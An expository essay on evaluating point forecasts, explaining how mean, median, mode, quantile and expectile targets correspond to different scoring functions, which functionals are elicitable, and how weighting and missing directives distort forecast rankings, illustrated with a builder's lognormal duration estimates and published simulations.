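# Working out what a forecaster is estimating before scoring it

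## How one belief can yield several correct answers

A point forecast is a single number given for an uncertain quantity, such as next year's economic growth, tomorrow's rainfall or a shop's coat sales in March. Evaluators usually grade point forecasts by comparing each number with what happened and averaging the errors. But a forecaster has usually considered many possible outcomes, some likelier than others, and there is more than one sensible way to reduce them to a single number. An evaluator who assumes the wrong method can wrongly judge a good forecaster to be biased or incompetent, or even suspect dishonesty.

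A forecaster's *predictive distribution* is the set of probabilities it assigns to all possible outcomes, whether or not it states them. A *functional* is a rule that turns a distribution into one number. The mean, median and mode are all functionals. The mean is the average of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The median is the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below, and the mode is the most likely value. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies, so the median is the 0.5-quantile. The 0.9-quantile is a cautious figure, since the outcome has only a one in ten chance of exceeding it.

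Which of these to report depends on the penalty for error, which the distribution doesn't specify. A *loss function* assigns a penalty to every pair of forecast and outcome. The best point forecast, which statisticians call the Bayes rule, is the number with the lowest expected loss under the forecaster's own predictive distribution. A different loss function can therefore make a different number best, even if the forecaster's beliefs stay the same.

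### Four answers to one question

Suppose a client asks a builder how many weeks a renovation will take. The builder's belief is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. Under this belief, the duration can't be negative and will probably be fairly short, but it could be much longer. The median is 10 weeks and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1. The belief is vague, with about a two-in-three chance that the job takes between 3.7 and 27 weeks. Its mode is $10e^{-1}$, or 3.7 weeks, its mean is $10e^{1/2}$, or 16.5 weeks, and its 0.9-quantile is 36 weeks.

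Under squared error, the loss is the square of the miss. For any forecast $x$ of the duration $Y$, the expected loss splits into two pieces:

$$E(x-Y)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (x-\mathrm{mean})^2$$

The builder can't change the variance, 467, so the best choice is to report the mean, 16.5, which removes the second piece.

Under absolute error, the loss is the size of the miss. Raising the forecast by one day increases the miss by a day if the job finishes before the forecast date and reduces it by a day if the job finishes after. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the expected loss as long as the outcome is more likely to lie above it than below it, which is true until the forecast reaches the median, 10.

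The same argument applies when overruns and early finishes have different costs. Suppose each week of overrun costs the client nine times as much as each week the job finishes early, because the family has to rent a flat in the meantime. Raising the forecast then lowers the expected cost until the chance of an overrun falls to one in ten, so the best answer is the 0.9-quantile, 36 weeks. In general, if each week the forecast is too low costs $b$ and each week it is too high costs $a$, the best answer is the quantile at level $b/(a+b)$.

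Finally, suppose the builder's crew runs a sweepstake with a prize for any guess within half a week of the true finish. Guesses outside that range win nothing, however close they are, so the builder should guess the mode, 3.7 weeks, where the probability density is highest. Strictly, the best guess is the midpoint of the interval of the chosen width most likely to contain the true finish. With half a week on either side, that midpoint is practically the same as the mode, but with five weeks on either side it is 6.2 weeks.

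Each of the four answers comes first in exactly one column of this table. Lower is better everywhere except in the last column.

| Answer, in weeks | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error | Expected cost if a week too low costs 9 and a week too high costs 1 | Chance of landing within half a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode, 3.7 | 13.2 | 631 | 117 | 6.6% |
| Median, 10 | 11.3 | 509 | 82 | 4.0% |
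| Mean, 16.5 | 12.6 | 467 | 63 | 2.1% |
| 0.9-quantile, 36 | 25.2 | 849 | 48 | 0.5% |

Suppose two builders share this belief and have the same information, but one always reports the median and the other the mean. The median-reporter ranks first on average absolute error, at about 11.3 against 12.6, and the mean-reporter ranks first on average squared error, at about 467 against 509. On any single job, the two measures agree about who came closer. The median-reporter is closer whenever the job takes less than 13.2 weeks, which happens 61% of the time. The reversal comes entirely from the long jobs. When a job takes 40 weeks, the median-reporter misses by 30 weeks and the mean-reporter by 23.5, and the squares of those errors are 900 and 553. A few gaps that large outweigh the median-reporter's smaller advantages on many shorter jobs.

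*What Is the Best Point Forecast?* (Rostami-Tabar, 2026) works through another lognormal series with a known distribution, whose mean is about 4.5 and median about 2.5. The best answer under absolute percentage error, which divides each miss by the outcome, is about 1, near the mode. (For a lognormal belief it is exactly the mode, so the builder facing that measure should also answer 3.7.) The paper also gives a case in which the mathematically correct answer is useless. A product that sells nothing on most days has a median demand of zero, so a forecaster who minimises absolute error will always predict zero sales.

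How much this matters depends on how lopsided the belief is. For a bell curve, the mean, median and mode are the same, and only the cautious quantile differs. For a lognormal belief, the mean exceeds the median by 65% when the log-standard deviation is 1, by 13% when it is 0.5, and by 0.5% when it is 0.1. The last difference is small enough for a builder quoting for a routine bathroom to ignore.

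### An informed forecaster who loses

The two builders knew equally much, but a mismatch can also make a well-informed forecaster score worse than people who know nothing, as a simulation in Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2010) shows. The forecasters predict the value of a volatile asset one day ahead. Each day's value is the square of a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero. The curve's variance is 0.05, plus 0.75 times the previous day's variance, plus 0.20 times the previous day's value. In the long run the values average 1, with many days close to zero and occasional spikes.

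Three forecasters compete over 100,000 days. The statistician knows the process and the current variance, and reports the true mean, which equals that variance. The optimist predicts 5 every day, and the pessimist predicts 0.05. Gneiting then added a fourth competitor, Mr. Bayes, who knows what the statistician knows and also which measure the evaluator will use. He reports the best number for that measure. The scores are averages, and lower is better.

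| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error (miss ÷ outcome) | Relative error (miss ÷ forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Among the original three, the statistician scores best on squared error but loses on the other three measures, twice to the pessimist and once to the optimist. Each loss occurs because the statistician reports a mean when some other summary would score better.

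The median minimizes expected absolute error. The asset's distribution is so lopsided that its median is only 0.455 times the variance, and the value falls below the statistician's forecast on about 68% of days. The pessimist's constant forecast of 0.05 is far too low, but because the value is also usually low, the pessimist beats the statistician by a hundredth of a point. The statistician scores 0.97, while Mr. Bayes, who has the same knowledge but reports the median, scores 0.86, a difference due entirely to the choice of summary.

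Absolute percentage error fails more severely. Dividing by an outcome close to zero produces an enormous penalty that is roughly proportional to the forecast, so smaller forecasts score better, and the three scores are in about the same ratio as forecasts of 1, 5 and 0.05. Mr. Bayes therefore forecast one ten-billionth, which misses almost every outcome by 100% and almost never by more, for a score of 1.00. Relative error, which divides by the forecast instead, favors high forecasts. The penalty for an overestimate can never exceed 1, because the miss is smaller than the forecast, while the penalty for an underestimate has no upper limit. The best report is 2.366 times the variance, and the optimist benefits from guessing high.

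Percentage errors are a poor choice for a series that keeps touching zero, and the huge figures in the third column reflect the handful of days on which the value came nearest to zero. But the second column uses an ordinary measure, and its ranking is still wrong. These measures are in regular use. Gneiting counted 32 articles in the 2008 volume of the *International Journal of Forecasting* that summarised performance by an average score. Of these, 21 used squared error, 10 absolute error and 8 absolute percentage error, with some using more than one. In three surveys of businesses from 1995 to 2007, between 44% and 52% of respondents used absolute percentage error.

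### Missing instructions

The statistician could have answered easily if someone had said which number to give. Murphy and Daan made this point about weather forecasting in 1985. They assumed that forecasters work under a *directive*, an instruction about what to report, such as "forecast the expected (or mean) value of the variable". An evaluator should then pick a measure on which a forecaster does best by following the directive. Squared error is one such measure for the mean. Murphy and Daan called such a measure *consistent* with the directive, and the term is still used.

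In practice the directive is often missing. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), who compared economists' point forecasts with their stated probabilities, observed that surveys simply ask people to predict an outcome, or to give their best prediction, "without definition of the word 'best'". Some respondents may give means, others medians or modes, and others quantiles because they want to avoid one kind of error more than the other. People who use the forecasts tend to assume they are all means. Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2019), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, find little justification for that assumption, and they include complex computer models among the forecasters with hidden directives. Several people may tune a weather model until its output looks right to them without ever writing down what "right" means.

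Gneiting's remedy is to tell forecasters in advance either the scoring function, which computes the penalty from the forecast and the outcome, or the functional they should report, such as the mean. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) applies the same advice to forecasts of political violence. Organisers who request a mean and then grade it by absolute error penalise forecasters for following instructions.

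Official forecasters have some guidance on what to estimate, but it isn't fully clear. In the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025), members of the US central bank's rate-setting committee give their projections of "the most likely outcomes" for growth, unemployment and inflation. Read literally, that phrase means the mode. The US Congressional Budget Office, or CBO (2026), aims for projections "in the middle of the range of likely outcomes", which sounds like a median but could also be a mean. The officials who submit projections may not all have the distinction between mode, median and mean in mind.

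The Federal Reserve's published figures summarize committee members' projections, which are themselves summaries of what each member believes. According to the FRED Blog's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, June 2026* (2026), 18 of the committee's 19 members submitted projections that month, and the release gives the median of them. This median is taken across people, so it does not turn each member's most likely outcome into the median of that member's own belief. If all 18 held the builder's belief and reported their most likely outcome, the published median would be 3.7, but each of them would put the chance of the true figure turning out higher at 84%.

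### The three parts of a target

The choice between mean, median and mode is only one of the things an evaluator has to get right. A *target* is what a report is an answer to, and it has three parts: which quantity or event, given which information, summarised by which functional. Schmidt and colleagues write an optimal forecast compactly as

$$X = \alpha(Y \mid \mathcal{F})$$

where $Y$ is the quantity, $\mathcal{F}$ is the *information set*, everything the forecaster could use when it made the forecast, and $\alpha$ is the functional. A mismatch in any one of the three can make a correct answer look like a mistake.

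Easily missed conditions can change what a forecast estimates. CBO's projections hold "under current law". If Congress cuts taxes two months later, CBO was not forecasting the growth that follows, and the miss is weak evidence against its economists. In the Federal Reserve's exercise, each participant assumes the monetary policy they consider appropriate. Two participants who disagree about interest rates are forecasting the economy under different policies, and at most one of those policies will be carried out.

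Mistakes about a forecaster's information set come mostly from hindsight. CBO published its projections in January 2026 but had finalised them on December 3, so a reader who faults them for ignoring news from late December is judging the agency on information it did not have.

A forecaster can report the right functional and still score worse than another forecaster who has more information. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, proved that if two forecasters both report the right functional, and one has all the other's information plus some more, the better-informed one gets the better expected score unless their forecasts coincide. The proof requires a score whose expected value is best only when the forecaster reports that functional. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) still defines forecast comparison in these terms. In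 Gneiting's simulation, a forecaster who knew only the long-run average would report 1 every day. That is the correct mean given that information, but the forecaster would still have a larger expected squared error than the statistician.

In the winter of 2025–26, newspapers compared mismatched functionals of an AI forecast. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human abilities in 2027. By then, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the takeoff had already moved to 2028. The team kept the story in 2027 because that was still his modal year and, as a co-author admitted in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, because it would have been annoying to change. When the group released a new model some months later, the Guardian, the Independent and others reported how far the forecast had slipped by comparing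 the old mode with a new figure that the model computed from median parameters. They also attributed that figure to Kokotajlo, although the parameters were his colleague Eli Lifland's.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected the record in January 2026 and acknowledged that the group had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. The newspapers were right that the forecast had moved later. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match top human experts, had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a forecast the group has since revised. Measuring from the modal year of 2027 instead of the 2028 median adds about a year to the shift that does not reflect any change in his view.

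## Which scores reward which targets

An evaluator who has chosen a target needs a score that gives the forecaster no advantage in reporting anything else. Some targets have many such scores, while others, including the mode of a continuous quantity, have none.

A scoring function $S(x,y)$ gives the penalty for reporting $x$ when the outcome turns out to be $y$. Let $T(F)$ be the value of a functional, such as the mean, under the distribution $F$. The score is *consistent* for that functional, relative to some class of distributions, if for every $F$ in the class and every report $x$

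$$E_F\,S(T(F),Y) \le E_F\,S(x,Y).$$

A score is *strictly consistent* for a functional $T$ if, for every distribution $F$ in the class considered, only the report $T(F)$ minimizes the expected score. A functional is *elicitable* if at least one strictly consistent score exists for it. Strictness matters because a score that gives everybody zero is consistent for every functional. Strict consistency also depends on the class of distributions. If a belief has infinite variance, every report has an infinite expected squared error, so squared error can't distinguish the mean from other reports. If the class contains only symmetric, single-peaked distributions, the mean, median and mode coincide, so one score can be strictly consistent for all three.

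Gneiting points out that a score is consistent for a functional exactly when the functional is an optimal report under that score. Finding the best report for a given score is therefore the reverse of finding the scores that favour a given report.

### Scores for means, quantiles and expectiles

The simplest check is to differentiate the expected score with respect to the report. For squared error the slope is $2(x-E\,Y)$, which is negative below the mean, zero at the mean and positive above it, so the mean is the unique minimizer. This slope is the expected value of $2(x-Y)$, and dropping the factor of 2 gives $V(x,y)=x-y$, an *identification function* for the mean. An identification function for a functional is a function of forecast and outcome whose expected value is zero exactly when the forecast equals that functional.

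For the $\alpha$-quantile, the usual score charges $\alpha$ for each unit by which the forecast is too low and $1-\alpha$ for each unit by which it is too high. If $F(x)$ is the probability that the outcome is at most $x$, the slope of the expected score is

$$(1-\alpha)F(x)-\alpha\,(1-F(x)) = F(x)-\alpha,$$

which is zero when a share $\alpha$ of the probability lies at or below the report. The identification function is $V(x,y)=\mathbf 1(x\ge y)-\alpha$, where $\mathbf 1(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The builder's client, who loses nine times as much from a week of overrun as from a week of early finish, has this loss with $\alpha=0.9$, multiplied by ten.

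An *expectile* applies the same asymmetry to squared errors. The score is $\lvert\mathbf 1(x\ge y)-\tau\rvert\,(x-y)^2$, and setting the slope of its expected value to zero gives

$$\tau\,E\max(Y-x,0) = (1-\tau)\,E\max(x-Y,0).$$

With $\tau=0.5$, the expectile is the mean. For the builder, whose belief is lognormal with a median of 10 weeks, the 0.9-expectile is 37.7 weeks. If the builder reports 37.7 weeks, the average overrun is 2.65 weeks, counting early finishes as zero, and the average amount by which the job finishes early, counting overruns as zero, is nine times that. The 0.9-quantile happens to be close, at 36 weeks, but it depends only on how often the job overruns, not by how much.

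Each of these scores belongs to a larger family. Savage proved in 1971 that, under mild smoothness conditions, the scores consistent for the mean are exactly the *Bregman functions*. To build one, take any convex function $\phi$, meaning one whose graph never dips below its tangents, and set

$$S(x,y)=\phi(y)-\big[\phi(x)+\phi'(x)(y-x)\big].$$

The penalty is the height of the curve at the outcome above the tangent drawn at the forecast. If $m$ is the mean, then

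$$E\,S(x,Y)-E\,S(m,Y)=\phi(m)-\phi(x)-\phi'(x)(m-x),$$

which is another height above a tangent, so it can't be negative. If $\phi$ is strictly convex, it is zero only at $x=m$. Choosing $\phi(y)=y^2$ gives squared error. Savage also showed that squared error is, up to a constant multiple, the only Bregman function that depends on the miss $x-y$ alone.

For quantiles, results by Thomson in 1979 and Saerens in 2000 give the *generalised piecewise linear* functions,

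$$S(x,y)=(\mathbf 1(x\ge y)-\alpha)\,(g(x)-g(y)),$$

where $g$ never decreases, and the score is strictly consistent if $g$ always increases. The freedom to choose $g$ reflects a property of quantiles: the median of the logarithm is the logarithm of the median. An evaluator can therefore measure absolute error in log-weeks and still reward the median. The mean has no such property. Squared error in log-weeks rewards $e^{E\log Y}$, which for the builder is 10 weeks and not the mean of 16.5.

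Gneiting added the family for expectiles, which combines the other two:

$$S(x,y)=\lvert\mathbf 1(x\ge y)-\tau\rvert\,\big(\phi(y)-\phi(x)-\phi'(x)(y-x)\big).$$

It is easy to verify that members of these families work. Showing that nothing else works takes an argument from Kent Osband's 1985 doctoral thesis. Consider a belief with only two possible outcomes, $a$ and $b$. At the optimal report, the expected slope of the score is zero, and so is the expected identification function. Both conditions put the same two probabilities on $a$ and $b$, so the ratio of the score's slope to $V$ must be the same for both outcomes. Since $a$ and $b$ were arbitrary, the ratio can depend only on the report:

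$$\frac{\partial S(x,y)}{\partial x}=h(x)\,V(x,y).$$

Integrating this equation gives the families above.

A competitor who reports the true functional has the best expected score under every consistent score, but the ranking of two wrong reports can depend heavily on which score is used. For example, economists score volatility forecasts with the Bregman function that has $\phi(y)=-\log y$, which is $y/x-\log(y/x)-1$. Its expected value for the builder's four possible answers is 0.50 for the mean, 0.65 for the median, 0.74 for the 0.9-quantile and 2.48 for the mode. Squared error also puts the mean first, but it places the mode (631) ahead of the 0.9-quantile (849). The reversal is possible because the mode, 3.7, and the 0.9-quantile, 36, lie on opposite sides of the mean. When two reports lie on the same side of the true value, strict consistency guarantees, under weak conditions, that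 the nearer one has the better expected score. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2018) calls this property order-sensitivity.

Sometimes an organisation knows which errors it dislikes but has no functional in mind. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (Taggart, 2022) describes such a case at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, which asked its forecasters for maximum temperatures without telling them which summary to give. A team there preferred five misses of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and a miss of 4°C. It also preferred a miss of 9°C and a perfect forecast to misses of 8°C and 4°C. Absolute error violates the first preference and squared error violates the second. The team chose Huber loss, which satisfies both because it is quadratic for misses up to 3°C and linear beyond that. Its identification function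 is the miss, capped at 3°C in either direction, and the summary it rewards lies between the median and the mean. The choice of loss therefore gave the forecasters a target, though one that few people would have thought to ask for.

### Why some targets have no score

Osband also found a quick way to rule a functional out. Suppose two distributions $F_0$ and $F_1$ have the same value $t$ of an elicitable functional, and a forecaster's belief is a mixture of them, with weight $p$ on $F_1$. Expected scores mix in the same proportions:

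$$E_{F_p}S(x,Y)=(1-p)\,E_{F_0}S(x,Y)+p\,E_{F_1}S(x,Y).$$

The report $t$ minimises both terms on the right, so it minimises their sum, and under strict consistency it is the only report that does. The mixture must therefore also have the value $t$. So an elicitable functional has *convex level sets*, meaning that any mixture of distributions that share a value also has that value. Ziegel (2013) gives the proof in this form in *Coherence and elicitability*.

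The variance fails the test. An outcome certain to be 0 and an outcome certain to be 1 both have variance 0, but an even mixture of them is a fair coin, with variance 1/4. Suppose a score gave forecasters who were certain of either outcome their best expected result when they reported a variance of 0. For any given report, the coin forecaster's expected score is the average of theirs, so the coin forecaster would also do best by reporting 0 instead of the true 1/4. The same example rules out scoring the width of an interval by itself, since each certain outcome has an interquartile range of 0 and the coin has one of 1.

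*Expected shortfall*, which bank regulators use, fails less obviously. It is the average outcome in the worst tail, such as the worst tenth of cases, which for the builder is 64 weeks. Suppose two jobs carry uncertain penalties for late completion. The first has a 90% chance of no penalty, a 5% chance of £10,000 and a 5% chance of £30,000. The second has a 90% chance of £15,000 and a 10% chance of £20,000. In both, the worst tenth averages £20,000. If a forecaster thinks a penalty is equally likely to follow either pattern, the worst tenth of the mixture includes the £30,000 outcomes, the £20,000 outcomes and some of the £15,000 ones, but none of the £10,000 ones. Its average is £21,250. The example follows a construction by Gneiting, who concluded that expected shortfall is not elicitable. Ziegel notes that Weber had already found the non-convex level sets in 2006.

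This is awkward for regulators because expected shortfall has the advantage over quantiles of being a *coherent* risk measure. Coherence requires, among other things, that the measured risk of two combined portfolios never exceed the sum of their separate risks, a condition quantiles can violate. Ziegel showed that expectiles, which include the mean, are the only elicitable coherent risk measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes.

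The mode passes Osband's test but is not elicitable for continuous quantities. For discrete outcomes, a score of 0 for an exact hit and 1 for anything else is strictly consistent for the mode. But a continuous quantity has zero probability of equalling any particular value, so every report would have an expected score of 1. Accepting near misses, as in the builders' sweepstake, rewards the midpoint of the most likely interval of the chosen width, which is a different functional. Gneiting left open whether another score could work, and Heinrich (2014), in *The mode functional is not elicitable*, proved that none could if the density may have any shape. A density can have a tall spike so thin that it holds almost no probability, and then even a very large sample may contain nothing near the mode.

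Even if we exclude thin spikes, which are rare in practice, no score reliably rewards reporting the mode. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, proved this for continuous densities with a single peak. Their proof starts from a nearly flat density on an interval, where a slight bump at either of two points makes that point the mode. As the bumps shrink, the two densities approach the same flat one, so in the limit reporting either point must give the same expected score. The same holds for every interval that contains both points. Comparing intervals of slightly different lengths then shows that the two reports receive the same score at almost every outcome outside the gap between them, and a further argument covers the gap. The score therefore barely depends on the report, so it can't reward the right one.

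The Federal Reserve therefore requests forecasts, "the most likely outcomes", that no score can reliably reward if growth and inflation are continuous. Rounding outcomes to a tenth of a percentage point would make them discrete and the hit-or-miss score usable again, but that score ignores the size of a miss. Approximate tests of mode forecasts do exist. The Bank of England's quarterly inflation report has published a mean, a median and a mode, and outsiders can score the first two without this difficulty.

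### Asking for several numbers at once

A forecaster who can't be scored on the variance alone can be scored on two numbers from which the evaluator computes it. Ask for the mean $r_1$ of the outcome and the mean $r_2$ of its square, and use the score

$$(r_1-y)^2+(r_2-y^2)^2.$$

Each term is squared error for a mean, so both reports should be honest, and the variance is $r_2-r_1^2$. The mean and variance determine $r_1$ and $r_2$, and vice versa, so the evaluator can instead ask for the mean and variance and convert them before scoring. *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (2025) still uses this pair as an example of joint elicitability. The coin counterexample no longer applies because the two certain outcomes have different means, and therefore different pairs of values.

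Expected shortfall is harder to rescue because no such conversion turns it into a set of ordinary means. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, nonetheless proved that it is elicitable together with the matching quantile, provided that the quantile is unique and the mean finite. This refuted a conjecture by Rafael Frongillo and Ian Kash. The idea is visible in one member of the family of scores that Fissler and Ziegel derived, written here for positive costs. For a reported quantile $v$, define

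$$X_v(y)=v+\frac{\max(y-v,0)}{1-\alpha}.$$

The expected value of $X_v$ is lowest when $v$ is the $\alpha$-quantile, and its lowest value is the expected shortfall. If $e$ is the reported shortfall, the joint score is

$$S(v,e,y)=\log e+\frac{X_v(y)}{e}.$$

Whatever positive $e$ the forecaster reports, the best $v$ is the quantile. With $v$ at the quantile, the expected score is $\log e$ plus the true shortfall divided by $e$, which is smallest when $e$ equals the true shortfall. The builder would report 36 and 64 weeks.

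The variance fits the same pattern because it is the lowest expected squared error a report can achieve, and the mean achieves it. Frongillo and Kash (2018), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, generalise this to a broad class of functionals that measure the lowest achievable expected loss. An evaluator can elicit that minimum together with the action that achieves it.

A supervisor can use the joint score to compare a bank's risk model with a standard one. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, simulated a bank whose internal model ignored useful information that the standard model used. The bank's model tended to pass traditional tests, which check only whether a model's estimates are correct given the information it uses, but comparing average scores showed that it was worse than the standard model.

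Frongillo and Kash define the *elicitation complexity* of a functional as the number of reports an evaluator needs to compute it. The variance has complexity 2. The square of the mean isn't elicitable, since it is 1 when the outcome is sure to be $-1$ and when it is sure to be $1$, but 0 for an even mixture of the two. Its complexity is still only 1, because the evaluator can ask for the mean and square it. The definition needs to restrict what the evaluator may ask for, usually to quantities that have an identification function. Otherwise a forecaster could encode an entire distribution in the digits of a single number, and every functional would have complexity 1.

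Under that restriction, no finite number of reports is enough to elicit the mode. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (Dearborn and Frongillo, 2018) begins with a short proof that the mode has no identification function. Take a density with two separate bumps of equal width, one centred on 0 with two-thirds of the probability and one centred on 4 with the rest. Its mode is 0, so an identification function $V(0,y)$ would average zero over the whole density. It would also average zero over the first bump alone, whose mode is also 0. By subtraction, it would then average zero over the second bump alone. This is a contradiction, because the second bump's mode is 4 and $V(0,y)$ should average zero only when the mode is 0.

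For a longer list of $k$ reports, the proof uses more than $k$ bumps. The heights of the bumps can then always be adjusted so that all $k$ reports stay the same but a different bump becomes the tallest. The result holds even for mixtures of bell curves. Shrinking the sweepstake's window doesn't solve the problem. Dearborn and Frongillo recount a simulation by Heinrich with a two-peaked density. For every width tried, the estimated midpoint landed nearer the taller peak in at most 438 of 1,000 trials. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved that, like the mode, certain features of a distribution's extreme tail have infinite complexity, including the index that describes how heavy the tail is.

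### Weights change the target

Evaluators often want some outcomes to count for more than others, and the obvious method is to multiply the score by a weight $w(y)$. If the belief has density $f$, the expected weighted score is

$$E[w(Y)\,S(x,Y)]=\int S(x,y)\,w(y)f(y)\,dy=E[w(Y)]\int S(x,y)\,f_w(y)\,dy,$$

where $f_w(y)=w(y)f(y)/E[w(Y)]$ is the density after reweighting by $w$. The factor in front doesn't depend on the report. The best report is therefore the original functional applied to the reweighted distribution, a theorem due to Gneiting. A forecaster who reports the ordinary median when the score has weights will lose to one who reports the median of a distribution that nobody believes.

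Absolute percentage error is such a score. Since $\lvert x-y\rvert/y$ is absolute error with weight $1/y$, it rewards the median of a density proportional to $f(y)/y$. In the builder's case, let $u=\log y$, so that $u$ follows a bell curve with mean $\log 10$ and variance 1. Dividing by $y$ multiplies the density by $e^{-u}$, and completing the square in the exponent gives

$$-\tfrac12(u-\log 10)^2-u=-\tfrac12(u-\log 10+1)^2+\text{constant}.$$

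The reweighted belief is the same bell curve moved down by 1. Its median is $10e^{-1}$, so the best report falls from 10 weeks to 3.7.

Relative error divides by the forecast and equals $y\,\lvert 1/x-1/y\rvert$. The absolute difference of reciprocals is a consistent score for the median, so the effective weight is $y$, which moves the bell curve up by 1. Squaring these errors makes the targets means instead of medians. The best reports for the same belief are then as follows.

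| Score | What it rewards | Best report, in weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Squared percentage error (squared miss ÷ squared outcome) | Mean after weighting by $1/y^2$ | 2.2 |
| Absolute percentage error (miss ÷ outcome) | Median after weighting by $1/y$ | 3.7 |
| Absolute error | Median | 10 |
| Squared error | Mean | 16.5 |
| Relative error (miss ÷ forecast) | Median after weighting by $y$ | 27.2 |
| Squared relative error (squared miss ÷ squared forecast) | Mean after weighting by $y$ | 44.8 |

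People graded on several of these scores at once generally can't do best on all of them. Gneiting cites the US Census Bureau, which planned to judge its population estimates against the 2010 census by five measures, including root mean squared error and mean absolute percentage error. In general, no single set of estimates minimises both of those errors.

Choosing which cases to score also weights them. If the client reviews the builder's forecasts only for jobs that took more than 20 weeks, every other job has weight 0. Under absolute error, the best forecast is then the median among jobs that long, which is 32 weeks, and a builder who honestly says 10 will look far too optimistic. Weights that depend only on what the forecaster knew in advance don't change the best forecast, because they are constants by the time the forecaster chooses a report. The client can therefore safely count large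 contracts double, but counting late ones double would change the best forecast.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

Many forecasts concern events that either happen (coded as 1) or don't (coded as 0). If the forecaster's probability that the event happens is $p$, the mean is $p$. The median and the mode are both 1 if $p$ is above one-half and 0 if it is below, so a forecaster who reports either gives only a yes or no.

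Absolute error shows how much difference this makes. The expected score of a report $x$ between 0 and 1 is

$$p(1-x)+(1-p)x=p+(1-2p)\,x,$$

a straight line, so the best report is always at one end. A forecaster who believes that rain has a 70% chance scores 0.42 on average by reporting 0.7 and 0.30 by reporting 1. Accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no calls, also rewards the forecaster only for being on the right side of one-half. It gives the same credit for calling rain at 51% as at 99%.

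To reward the probability, an evaluator needs a score that is consistent for the mean. The *Brier score* is squared error, $(x-y)^2$. On this score the rain forecaster expects 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting 1. The *log score* is $-\log x$ if the event happens and $-\log(1-x)$ if it doesn't. The slope of its expected value is

$$\frac{x-p}{x(1-x)},$$

which is again zero only at $x=p$. Both are Bregman functions, and so are all other well-behaved scores that reward honest probabilities of a single event. They differ in how they treat confident mistakes. A report of 1 for an event that fails to happen costs 1 on the Brier score and is infinitely bad on the log score.

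Some scores accept probabilities or other graded reports but still reward a bare guess at the outcome. Frongillo and Kash give the example of hinge loss, which a common family of machine-learning classifiers minimises in training. With outcomes coded as $-1$ and 1, a forecaster can report any value in between, but the best report is 1 when $p$ exceeds one-half and $-1$ when it is below. The best report therefore shows which outcome is more likely, but not how likely it is.

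Asymmetric costs move the threshold for a yes. The 0.9-quantile of a yes-or-no outcome is 1 as soon as $p$ exceeds 10%, so a forecaster asked for that quantile should say "rain" when rain has a 20% chance. Weights have a different effect, because they distort the probability itself. If the evaluator uses the Brier score but counts cases in which the event happened nine times as heavily as the others, the best report is

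$$\frac{9p}{9p+(1-p)}.$$

A forecaster who believes that rain has a 20% chance should then report 69%. It would rain on about a fifth of such days, and anyone who read the reports as plain probabilities would conclude that the forecaster badly exaggerates the risk.

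## What a forecasting record can reveal about the target

When the directive is missing, an evaluator has to infer the target from past forecasts and outcomes. Outcomes fall below a good median forecast about half the time, and below a good 0.9-quantile forecast about nine times in ten. But inferring the target from these frequencies requires assuming that the forecaster's beliefs were sound, so an evaluator who wants to test those beliefs has to assume the target instead.

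### Several tests in one

In 1969 Mincer and Zarnowitz proposed what became the standard check on a point forecast. The evaluator fits a straight line to the outcomes $y$ and the forecasts $x$,

$$y=\beta_0+\beta_1x+u,$$

and asks whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. A close relative of this test asks whether the errors average zero and whether any *instrument* predicts them. An instrument is a variable known when the forecast was made, such as the previous quarter's growth. Economists call forecasters who pass rational, meaning that they used their information efficiently.

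A rational forecaster is only sure to pass, though, if it reports the mean and had the information the evaluator thinks it had. If the statistics office publishes last quarter's growth a day after the forecast, that figure may well predict the error. A failed test is therefore evidence against the combined assumptions about rationality, loss and information, but it doesn't show which one is false, a difficulty known as the *joint-hypothesis problem*.

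In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) worked out how much the assumed loss matters, using the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly US survey that asks for point forecasts without giving an objective. Of the 108 people who had taken part for at least 20 quarters, 90 underpredicted nominal output growth on average, and the typical shortfall was 0.6 percentage points a year. At the 5% significance level, 29 of the 108 failed the Mincer–Zarnowitz test, compared with about five expected by chance alone.

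Asymmetric costs could produce the same pattern. Let $e=y-x$ be the error, and suppose that the forecaster multiplies squared errors by $\alpha$ when the forecast is too low and by $1-\alpha$ when it is too high. The best report is then the $\alpha$-expectile. Since $\max(e,0)=(\lvert e\rvert+e)/2$ and $\max(-e,0)=(\lvert e\rvert-e)/2$, its defining condition, $\alpha\,E\max(e,0)=(1-\alpha)\,E\max(-e,0)$, simplifies to

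$$E\,e=(1-2\alpha)\,E\lvert e\rvert.$$

A perfectly rational forecaster's average signed error is a fixed share of its average absolute error. If $\alpha=0.4$, overpredictions count one and a half times as much as underpredictions, and the share is 20%. If its absolute error averages 2 points, the forecaster should underpredict by 0.4 points on average.

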